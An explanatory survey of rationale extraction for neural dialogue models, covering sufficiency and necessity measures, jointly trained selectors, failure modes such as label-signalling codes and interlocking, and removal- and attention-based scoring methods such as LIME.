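# Rationale extraction in neural dialogue generation: selecting the input words that explain a response

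## What a rationale extractor does in a dialogue system

Rationale extraction explains a language model's output by selecting a few of its input words. Suppose a person sends a dialogue system the message "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" and the system responds "I don't know". A reader explaining that response would probably mark the words *mean*, *doesn't* and *matter*, because they express the complaint that the response evades. The marked words form a rationale, which is a subset of the input words that a person or program offers to explain a response. A rationale extractor is any procedure that selects a rationale automatically, whether or not it involves training.

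The response in this exchange came from a small dialogue model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) trained on about 14 million two-line exchanges from film subtitles for *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. It was one of the model's better responses. The input is everything the model conditions on before it responds. Here that is a single message, but in a longer conversation it includes the earlier turns and any instructions. The response is the text to explain. It may be the model's own output, as it is here, or a reply that a person wrote and to which the model only assigns a probability. A rationale in this sense consists only of words selected from the input. An explanation written in new sentences, such as "The system is avoiding the question", is a free-text rationale. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models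 with Varied Explanations*, treats the two as separate forms of explanation and calls the selected words highlight explanations.

A user who gets an answer based on supplied documents may wonder whether it is correct and ask, in the words of *TokenShapley* (2025), "Which part of the context led the model to produce this response?" Developers want explanations that reveal faults they can't find from the output alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted such a fault in a translation model to see whether their method would find it. Their training data contained about 6,000 English sentences with informal French translations, each with "However" added to the start of the English, and a million other sentence pairs without that word on the English side. The model translated "However, you might think this is good" into passable but informal French, and the extractor linked "However" to the informal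 *tu* and *peux*, a connection with no basis in grammar.

### How a response gets its probability

A neural dialogue model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens produced so far. A decoding rule picks one of them, often by random sampling, and the next step starts with that token in place. If *x* is the input and *y* is a response of *N* tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

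$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Suppose a model treats "I don't know" as three tokens and gives probability 0.4 to "I", 0.5 to "don't" after "I", and 0.625 to "know" after "I don't". The response has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.125. Such products shrink as responses get longer, which makes them hard to compare, so researchers usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token and is lower for more predictable text. Here the negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.916, 0.693 and 0.470. Their average is 0.693, so the perplexity is 2. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had faced two equally likely tokens at every step.

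The response used in this calculation need not be one the model generated. In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, the central study of the subject for dialogue, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) explain the probability of the human reply recorded in the data. They argue that a generated response is only one sample from the model's distribution, and that errors build up during sampling. The drawback is that the explanation may concern a sentence the model would never have produced. The two models they studied, both fine-tuned on the everyday conversations in DailyDialog, had test perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83. This means that even a well-fitted model was, on average, about as uncertain at each token of a human reply as if it had a dozen equally likely candidates.

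### Selecting words and checking the selection

A mask is a list with a 1 for each input word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. For the seven words of the opening message, ignoring the question mark, the rationale *mean*, *doesn't*, *matter* corresponds to the mask 0 0 0 1 0 1 1. Some extractors produce the mask directly. Others first compute an importance score for each word, a number that expresses how much the word contributed to the response, and keep the words with the highest scores. If *What* scored 0.9, *you* 0.7 and every other word less than 0.1, keeping the top two would give the mask 1 0 1 0 0 0 0. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, note that the kept words may lie anywhere in the text or form one continuous run. A continuous phrase is easier for a human reader to understand than scattered words, but requiring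 one can force the extractor to include words that contributed nothing.

A rationale's sufficiency is the degree to which the model still produces the response from the rationale alone. Its necessity is the degree to which the response becomes less likely when the rationale is removed. Tuan and colleagues measure sufficiency as the perplexity of the response given only the rationale. To measure necessity, they in effect divide the perplexity of the response after the rationale is removed by its perplexity with the full input, so a value of 1 means the removal made no difference.

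The table gives invented perplexities for "I don't know" under five versions of the opening message.

| Words the model receives | Perplexity of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| the whole message | 2.0 |
| only *mean*, *doesn't*, *matter* | 9.0 |
| the message without those three words | 2.1 |
| only *What*, *you* | 2.2 |
| the message without those two words | 8.0 |

By these numbers, *What* and *you* make a good rationale. With only these two words as input, the response is almost as predictable as with the full input, and removing them multiplies the perplexity by four. The more natural-looking choice does badly on both tests, and removing it multiplies the perplexity by only 1.05.

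A rationale can be sufficient without being necessary. If *What* and the question mark were each enough to produce "I don't know", removing *What* would change little, because the question mark would still produce the response. Sufficiency is also uninformative without a limit on length, since the whole message is always a sufficient rationale for its own response.

In text classification, where most of these methods come from, researchers usually call necessity "comprehensiveness" and measure it by the change in a label's probability instead of a sentence's perplexity. Chrysostomou and Aletras define it as the drop in the predicted label's probability when they mask the rationale, counting any rise as zero. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) sets a stricter condition, under which nobody should be able to infer the correct label from the remaining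 words. That condition would be hard to apply to dialogue, where "I don't know" is a possible response to almost any set of remaining words.

### A plausible rationale that is unfaithful

The table's contrast between two rationales is based on what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in their model. They generated 50 altered versions of "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", ran the model on each, and estimated how strongly the presence of each original word was associated with each word of the response. Only *What* and *you* had much influence. They concluded that the model had probably memorised a connection between question words and stock responses. If an extractor had returned *mean*, *doesn't* and *matter* instead, a user would have concluded that the system had registered the complaint and declined to answer it.

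In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The three content words are a plausible but unfaithful explanation of this model's response, while *What* and *you* look like a poor explanation but are much more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning.

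One exchange from a deliberately mediocre model is weak evidence for a general warning. The model's attention weights, which govern how much each input position contributes to the next token, pointed to the same two words, but researchers dispute whether attention is itself a faithful explanation. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) provide broader evidence in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They applied ten kinds of disturbance to the inputs of dialogue models on four datasets of multi-turn conversations. The common architectures of the time were rarely sensitive to missing or reordered utterances, or to shuffled words. A rationale that assumes such a model reads the conversation in an orderly way is therefore likely to be wrong, even if it looks sensible. These results date from well before today's large language models and are little evidence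 of how those models use a conversation, but the source of the mistake remains, because people mark the words that they themselves would have responded to.

### Built into the model or applied afterwards

Rationale extractors come in two designs. In the built-in design, the extractor selects some words from the full input, and a second component computes the output from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two such components together to predict ratings from beer reviews. A dialogue system built this way might receive "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", select *What* and *you*, and generate its response from only those two words.

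This design is attractive because the discarded words cannot reach the second component. For this reason, Chrysostomou and Aletras describe such models as inherently faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that researchers have to verify like any other. Their caution seems right here, because the guarantee covers only the second component. The extractor has processed the whole message, and its decision to keep *What* may have depended on words that it then discarded. Another drawback is that models working from a concise rationale tend to be less accurate than models with the full text, as Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) observe of language-understanding tasks in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*.

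In the after-the-fact design, a finished model produces its response from the whole input, and a separate procedure then works out which words mattered. This design suits the large assistants people now use because it doesn't require rebuilding or retraining them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method only requires sending the model inputs and collecting its outputs. Tuan and colleagues' method, which scores input words by removing them, also needs the token probabilities. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the design to conversations in which an assistant also calls external tools. It scores every token before a chosen assistant turn by its influence on that turn, then combines the token scores into scores for sentences and turns. Unlike a model with a built-in extractor, the model has access to every word, so the selected words are a hypothesis about its computation and need testing.

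Papers use the term "rationale extractor" differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras use it only for the component of a built-in system that selects the rationale, which Lei and colleagues call a generator. In the wider sense, it means any procedure that selects a rationale, so it covers both designs.

### Why dialogue is harder to explain than classification or translation

A sentiment classifier chooses among a handful of labels, two or three in each of the six review datasets that Chrysostomou and Aletras used. To find out whether a word matters, a researcher deletes it and checks how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A dialogue model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 different ten-token sequences. If a word is deleted from the input, the model may well produce a different sentence, and there is no fixed set of labels against which to measure the change.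 Researchers therefore usually hold one response fixed and measure how its probability changes. Tuan and colleagues point out that a token that started with a high probability can show the largest absolute drop simply because it had more probability to lose, so they compare relative changes.

Many responses can also be equally good. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, gave the same conversations to five language models and checked the responses by hand, editing any that were incoherent. In one conversation, a couple are planning their wedding, and one of them says the airline is offering discount tickets "on a honeymoon package in..." The five models completed the sentence with the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. An extractor could reasonably select *honeymoon*, *package* and *in* for any of these responses. Those words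 explain why a model named a romantic destination but not why it chose Bali over Fiji, which is a larger gap than a classifier's rationale usually leaves. Possibly no words in the input explain that choice, since it may depend on the model's training or on random sampling.

Translation, like dialogue, has a large output space and many acceptable outputs, but it is easier to explain because the output has to preserve the content of the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had two automatic systems and a native speaker translate "Students said they looked forward to his class" into German. The three translations differed, but their explanations grouped mostly around the same two English phrases. A dialogue response answers its input without restating it. When "Good, thank you" answers "How are you?", no word of the question means "good", and the response depends on the question as a whole. The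 only word they share, *you*, is a misleading clue because it refers to a different person each time. Tuan and colleagues found even looser links in their own explanations, such as "thanks" tied to a polite "would like" in the message.

To validate their method on pronunciation, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola labelled by hand which letters of 100 words correspond to which sounds, then compared the extractor's output with those labels. The same check isn't possible for a response like "Good, thank you", because nobody can label which input words correspond to which words of the response.

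## Extractors trained together with the model they explain

A built-in extractor usually learns which words to select without examples of good rationales. Lei and colleagues had ratings for their beer reviews, but nobody had marked the words in the training reviews that justified those ratings. They therefore trained the selector network, which chooses the words, together with the predictor network, which receives only those words, and used errors in the predicted rating to correct both. Nearly all later studies of joint training also use models that predict ratings or labels, so most of the evidence about dialogue is indirect.

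### How the two networks learn

The selector computes a probability for each word and then draws a mask at random, keeping each word with its own probability. In the simpler version, the draws are independent of one another. In the recurrent version, earlier draws affect later ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The predictor then turns the kept words into a rating. If *x* is the text, *y* the true rating, *m* the mask and *f* the predictor, the cost of that mask is

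$$\text{cost}(m) = \lVert f(m \circ x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

where *m* ∘ *x* stands for the words that the mask keeps. The first term is the squared error of the rating. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping, so scattered words cost more than a phrase. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much length and scatter matter. In the beer experiment, Lei and colleagues made λ₂ twice as large as λ₁.

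With those weights, the penalties can noticeably change which words are kept. In "What do you mean it doesn't matter", keeping only *What* and *you* means two kept words and three switches, for a penalty of 2λ₁ + 3λ₂, or 8λ₁. Keeping *What do you* means three kept words and one switch, for a penalty of 5λ₁. A selector trained this way would tend to include *do*, although that word had little influence on the response in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's model.

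Training the predictor is routine, because a small change in its parameters changes the loss slightly, and the training algorithm can reduce the loss in small steps. The selector can't be trained this way, because a slight rise in the probability of selecting a word usually leaves the mask unchanged, and when the mask does change, the loss jumps. The average loss over all possible masks does vary smoothly with the probabilities, but a review of 145 words, about the average length in the beer data, has 2^145 masks, which is too many to enumerate.

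Lei and colleagues got round this with a score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. Let *p*(*m*) be the probability that the selector draws mask *m*. The gradient of log *p*(*m*) is the gradient of *p*(*m*) divided by *p*(*m*), so

$$\nabla \sum_m p(m)\,\text{cost}(m) = \sum_m p(m)\,\text{cost}(m)\,\nabla \log p(m)$$

The right-hand side is again an average over masks drawn by the selector, so a few random masks are enough to estimate it without going through all 2^145 of them.

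The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the selector keeps a useful word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.8 without it. Raising the probability lowers the average loss at a rate of 0.6, so the true gradient is −0.6. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and a draw that drops it gives 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. These average to −0.6, but the 0.4 estimate has the wrong sign and would make the selector less likely to keep the useful word.

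This noise can make results vary widely between training runs. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained Lei and colleagues' design five times on sentences labelled positive or negative, changing only the random seed. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. They also found that the selector tended to keep either the whole text or nothing.

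### The beer-review experiment

The original experiment drew on about 1.5 million beer reviews, with separate ratings for qualities such as appearance, smell and palate. People who like how a beer looks tend to like how it smells, so a selector could predict the appearance rating from words about smell. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues chose, for each quality, 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. They tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the quality it described. Precision is the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the quality being predicted.

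| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector with independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All four methods selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two qualities. The trained selectors clearly did best, and the predictor's error was close to that of a model given the full text. But this precision measures plausibility, because it compares the selection with human labels. It is also lenient, since even a comma counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence.

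A second experiment used material closer to conversation: similar questions had to be found on a help forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system, where people often bury the problem in irrelevant detail. Search results were scored by mean average precision, which measures how well they are ranked. The recurrent selector scored 54.6 using about 12% of the words, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question and 60.0 for the title alone. The selected words sometimes included error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help find the same problem elsewhere.

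### Signalling the answer through the choice of words

The shared loss rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the answer, including one that works as a code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the simplest case. The selector infers the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word for one label and only the last word for the other. The predictor learns this code and always predicts the correct label. The rationale is short and sufficient but contains none of the evidence for the label.

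The same could happen in dialogue. Suppose a system's training data contains two common replies to complaints, "I don't know" and "I'm sorry". Given "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", the selector uses *What* and *you* to identify "I don't know" as the more likely reply, but passes only *it* to the predictor. For messages that call for "I'm sorry", it passes only *do*. The predictor learns to produce "I don't know" from *it* and "I'm sorry" from *do*. A user who asks for an explanation of "I don't know" sees only *it*, which is accurate for the predictor but omits *What* and *you*, the words that determined the response.

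A selector can encode much more information in its choice of words when the conversation is long. There are 21 ways to choose two words from a seven-word message, but about 75 million ways to choose five words from a 100-word conversation, enough to convey 26 bits. At a perplexity of 12, roughly what Tuan and colleagues' models reached, specifying a ten-token human reply takes about 36 bits. A selector with access to the reply could in principle pass most of that information to the predictor through the positions of the chosen words alone. It is unknown whether real networks would learn such an elaborate code.

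Simple codes arise in practice. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested a selector that received the label predicted from the full text as an extra input. When a review described a beer as cloudy, yellowish and similar to swamp water, this selector chose "looks", the full stop before it, and the word "no" twice. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) notes that the usual training goal, to make the rationale as informative as possible about the label, does not rule out such codes if the networks are powerful enough to develop one.

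*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* addresses this problem with a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. Training penalizes the selector unless the main predictor's loss is lower than the complement predictor's by a fixed margin. This builds a necessity test into training, because a selector that signals the label with a code leaves the real evidence among the dropped words, where the complement predictor can use it. With the third network added, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the swamp-water review.

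In the dialogue example, the complement predictor would receive *What* and *you* and could predict "I don't know" from them, so training would push the selector to keep those words. The remedy probably works less well for bland responses like this one, because the complement predictor could often predict them even if the selector had kept all the right words. The penalty would then push the selector to keep more and more words.

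*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) prevents codes differently, by training two selectors against each other. One selects evidence of a label from texts that have it, and the other selects similar-looking evidence from texts that don't. Since almost every text contains commas and full stops, the second selector can easily copy a punctuation code, so the code no longer helps the first. This method requires a fixed list of labels, which open-ended dialogue doesn't have.

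### Getting stuck on a poor selection

Joint training can also fail without any code, through what *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls interlocking. The paper analyses a text of two sentences, of which the first is better evidence for the label. If the selector starts by choosing the second sentence, the predictor learns to use only that one. If the selector then switches to the first, the predictor makes large errors because it has never received such input, and the selector switches back. In the paper's numerical example, the loss is 2 when both networks rely on the second sentence and 1 when both rely on the first. Starting from the second sentence, the loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does. Neither network can lower the loss alone, so both stay with the worse sentence.

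Better tuning doesn't remove the cause. For any fixed predictor, the average loss changes linearly as the selector moves its probability from one sentence to the other. If the predictor is always the best one for the current selector, the loss follows the lowest of many such lines at each point, which gives a curve that bulges upwards. Its low points are at the ends, where the selector always chooses the same sentence. Training that starts near the wrong end tends to end up there.

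A dialogue system could get stuck in the same way. If its selector started by keeping words only from the latest message, the predictor would never learn to use earlier turns, so selecting words from those turns would not improve its predictions.

The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. This predictor keeps learning about sentences that the selector rarely chooses, and training narrows the gap between the two predictors. After training, only the original predictor is used, so dropped sentences still can't reach it. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and that it adds another setting to tune.

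A strange selection may accurately show what the predictor relied on, so it isn't always a sign of failed training. In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a selector that picked the phrase "received a lukewarm response" to explain a negative movie review. They treat this as a shortcut, because other people's opinions don't make a film bad. But the predictor may have relied on exactly that phrase. The selection of *what* and *you* in the opening example is a similar case. Training the selector to avoid such phrases helps only if the predictor stops relying on them too.

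### Separate training and control over length

FRESH, a method by Jain and colleagues, selects the words and trains the final classifier in separate steps. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the full text and uses that classifier's attention weights or gradients to score each word's importance. It then keeps a fixed share of the text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and trains a new classifier on the kept words alone. Because the steps are separate, training needs no score-function gradient and doesn't reward the selector for signalling the label to the final classifier through its choice of words.

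The table gives the F1 score of each method's best version on five classification tasks. Every method used the pretrained language model BERT or a close variant.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
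| Movie reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH did better on four of the five tasks and varied less between runs. Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict the labels from the extracted passages. On movie reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH passages and 84% with random passages of the same length. On reading comprehension, they were right 69% and 65% of the time, so the FRESH passages were hardly more useful than random ones.

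FRESH's guarantee applies to the new classifier, which had access only to the kept words, and not to the original model that supplied the scores. This limits its use for explaining an existing dialogue model, because applying it to an assistant would produce a second assistant and explain that one instead. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier used it.

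Paranjape and colleagues kept joint training but replaced the penalty on length, which they found pushed too hard for short rationales at the expense of accuracy. They set a target share π, such as 10% of the text, and penalise the selector for departing from it in either direction. If the selector keeps sentence *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, the penalty for that sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

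$$p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1 - p_j) \log \frac{1 - p_j}{1 - \pi}$$

With π = 0.1, the penalty is zero at *p*ⱼ = 0.1, about 0.07 at 0.01 and about 1.76 at 0.9. The selector can still keep an important sentence with high probability if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Paranjape and colleagues derive this term from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what is needed to predict the output. They found REINFORCE unstable and used a smooth approximation to the random draws instead.

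Paranjape and colleagues' method selects whole sentences, so it would often have little to choose from in a short dialogue message. On movie reviews it scored 84.0, compared with 78.6 for a model trained with the older length penalty and 91.0 for a model that read the full text. Training it with human rationales for a quarter of the examples brought it within a point of the full-text model on fact verification and reading comprehension. On movie reviews these rationales raised the score only to 85.4, so their claim that such annotations can close the gap with the full-text model doesn't hold for every task.

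### Training for several goals at once

To avoid the usual loss of accuracy from hiding words, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, let the model use the full input and train an extractor alongside it. Their total loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_f L_{\text{faith}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The first part measures errors in the label. The second rewards rationales that are sufficient and necessary for the model's prediction, and the third rewards similarity to rationales that people marked. The weights α_f and α_p balance the three parts. On five text datasets, the best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a combined score for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility.

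That figure needs some caution because UNIREX trains on sufficiency and necessity, the same measures of faithfulness used in the combined score. If the extractor and the model are separate networks, the human rationales train the extractor to imitate people, while the faithfulness loss trains the model to depend on whatever the extractor selects. The rationale may then be faithful, but only because training changed the model to fit it. A developer who wants to know how an existing dialogue system works needs to keep the model fixed and adapt the extractor to it.

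*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) partly addresses this by using the faithfulness loss to correct the extractor too. Keeping only the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing choice, so it provides no gradient for training the extractor. REFER therefore selects words twice, once with the current scores and once with scores shifted according to the loss, and uses the difference between the two selections as the gradient. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report combined scores 11% higher than earlier methods on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 3% higher on commonsense questions. REFER still trains the model for explainability, so it too explains an altered model.

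### Why pretrained models made selection worse

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found, in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, that selectors did worse on beer reviews with a better language model. They compared the selected words with human annotations using F1, here out of 100. Lei and colleagues' design scored 44.9 with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. Three later designs also did worse with BERT, by between 12 and 18 points.

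In nearly 48% of the test reviews, the BERT version predicted the right label from a poor rationale. The rationale contained at most a fifth of the words that people had marked, and at least 30% of it was punctuation and function words such as pronouns and articles. Yuan and colleagues attribute these poor selections to the way BERT represents words. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every token, so the tokens' representations are similar by the last layer. The selector then cannot easily separate evidence from filler, while the predictor is strong enough to get the right label from either.

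PLMR selects words in the earlier layers, where tokens are still distinct, and uses the later layers for prediction. It also removes irrelevant tokens along the way and uses the full text during training to guide the predictor's output. Its reported F1 scores are up to 17% higher than those of earlier methods with pretrained models and up to 9% higher than those of methods with small recurrent networks. Dialogue models mix information between tokens in a similar way, so their tokens could well become less distinct in later layers too. However, the experiments covered only text classification, and the main analysis used a model of 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

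### From a label to a response

The joint objective is easy to write down for a response. Let *x* be the input and *y* a recorded human reply of *N* tokens. The selector *q* draws one mask for the whole reply, and the dialogue model *p* has to predict the reply from the kept words. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid x, y)} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid m \circ x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - \lambda \sum_t m_t \right]$$

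The selector receives the reply because its task is to explain a reply that already exists. This makes signalling easier, as it did for the beer-review selector that received the predicted label. The objective also produces a single rationale for the whole reply. If a travel assistant answers "Bali is lovely, but book early", one rationale has to cover both the destination and the advice, and it can't show which input words led to which part.

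A more precise explanation would have a separate mask for each token. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, argue that joint training is infeasible with separate masks. A classifier makes one prediction per text, so it can process only the words its rationale keeps. A language model trained on a sequence of *T* tokens makes *T* predictions, each with its own rationale. It computes one internal representation per token and reuses it for all later predictions, which saves time but lets information from excluded words reach those predictions.

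Suppose the response to the opening message is "I don't know", the rationale for *don't* is *What*, and the rationale for *know* consists of *you* and the response token *don't*. The model used *What* to compute its representation of *don't*. When it reuses that representation to predict *know*, it also uses information about *What*, even though *What* isn't in the rationale for *know*.

The leak disappears if the model recomputes every representation from scratch for each prediction. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention compares each token with every other, which takes on the order of *T*² operations for a sequence of *T* tokens. Repeating this for *T* predictions takes on the order of *T*³ operations, so training on a 1,000-token conversation requires about a thousand times as much computation.

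This argument doesn't apply to the objective with one mask per response. With a single mask, the model can process the kept words once and use them for every token, so the amount of computation alone doesn't rule it out. Vafa and colleagues also show that, for any given predictor, the best selector always chooses the single best mask for each example, so randomness gains nothing in the end. They therefore search for that mask directly with greedy rationalization, which adds words one at a time. They tested it on language modelling and translation, not on dialogue.

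### The nearest case in dialogue

No published extractor appears to have been trained jointly with a model that generates open-ended responses, although such work may exist under another name. *Toward Interpretability of Dual-Encoder Models for Dialogue Response Suggestions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) comes closest, but it builds on a system that chooses a reply from a list. This system, a dual encoder, uses one network to represent the conversation and another to represent each candidate reply, then picks the candidate whose representation best matches that of the conversation.

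Li and colleagues added attention weights that show which words of a conversation most affect its match with a candidate response. Their model compares every word of the conversation with every word of the candidate and gives a conversation word more weight if it closely matches at least one candidate word. This alone put too much weight on words such as *about* and *perhaps*, so they added a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model forms a second summary of the conversation with the weights reversed, so that unimportant words dominate. A separate network estimates how much this summary reveals about the correct response, and training reduces that amount. The idea resembles the complement predictor in that the leftover words should be of little use for finding the answer.

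They also mixed each word's original representation back into the network's output, because several layers of processing blend the words' representations together and blur the weights. Recall@1 is the percentage of conversations in which the model ranks the true response first. The model ranked 20 candidate responses on Persona, a set of casual conversations, and 1,000 on Ubuntu, a set of technical support conversations.

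| Model | Persona | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| with attention | 35.8 | 15.9 |
| with attention and the penalty | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| with attention and original word representations | 36.2 | 15.3 |
| with all three | 38.1 | 15.6 |

Attention doubled accuracy on Ubuntu, and the penalty added about two points on Persona, so the changes made to aid explanation did not reduce accuracy in these tests. The evidence that they improved the explanations is much weaker. In one conversation, where a speaker complains about unfair treatment by friends, Li and colleagues considered the words highlighted by the full model more reasonable than those highlighted without the penalty. They left a rigorous evaluation for future work. The weights are also not a rationale in the strict sense, because every word keeps some weight and can still affect the choice of response.

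## Scoring input words by removing them

To explain an existing dialogue model, researchers usually compute importance scores for its input words. Some scores come from quantities inside the model, such as attention weights and gradients. Others come from rerunning the model with some words removed. Tuan and colleagues' method for dialogue, LERG (local explanation of response generation), removes words and builds on two older scores, LIME and the Shapley value.

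### Attention weights and gradients

An attention mechanism gives each input position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then passes the weighted average of the positions' internal representations to the next part of the network. A word with a large weight can seem important, and getting the weights requires no extra computation.

A gradient score measures how sensitive the output is to a word. Each word enters the model as a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output probability changes when those numbers change slightly. The score is the size of that rate:

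$$g_t = \left| \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the words, but a gradient measures the effect of a slight change to a word, and removing the word is a larger change. Suppose a single word raises the probability of a response from 0.5 to 0.99 along an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat at 0.99, so the word's gradient is close to zero, although removing the word would nearly halve the probability.

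*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes the main objection to using attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, all the averages were below 0.15.

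Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative film review, the network put a large weight on *waste* and predicted 0.01, meaning negative. When they moved the attention to other words, such as *was*, and kept the rest of the network fixed, the prediction was still 0.01. The large weight on *waste* therefore wasn't necessary for the prediction, even though highlighting that word would have been a satisfying explanation of it.

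The alternative weights came from a search, though, and the trained network would not have computed them for that review. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and propose four tests for when it can be used as one. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), one of these tests still suggests that attention isn't always faithful, because Wiegreffe and Pinter could train networks to use different attention weights.

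Recurrent networks probably cause part of the trouble because they mix information from the whole text into every position, so the weight on *waste* also reflects its neighbours. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that represents each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both film reviews and newsgroup posts. None of these experiments involved generating text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* points out that the debate mostly concerns recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. The objection is therefore a good reason to check attention weights against removal in a dialogue model, but it doesn't prove that they fail there.

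### Fitting a linear model with LIME

Leave-one-out scores miss words that can substitute for each other, such as *What* and the question mark when either is enough to produce "I don't know". To detect their influence, a method has to remove several words at once. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods that remove parts of the input, which differ in how they remove them, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into an explanation.

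One of them is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed for classifiers. It creates many shortened versions of a text, first choosing at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the model on each version and fits a simple linear model to the results. If *m* is a mask and *m* ∘ *x* stands for the words it keeps, LIME chooses the scores *w* that minimise

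$$\sum_m \pi(m)\Bigl(P(y \mid m \circ x) - \sum_i w_i m_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(m) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,\, m \circ x)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The scores of the words kept in a shortened version of the text should add up to roughly the probability the model gave for that version. Versions closer to the original count more. *D* measures a version's distance from the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with that distance. For text, LIME also limits the number of words with a nonzero score to keep the explanation short.

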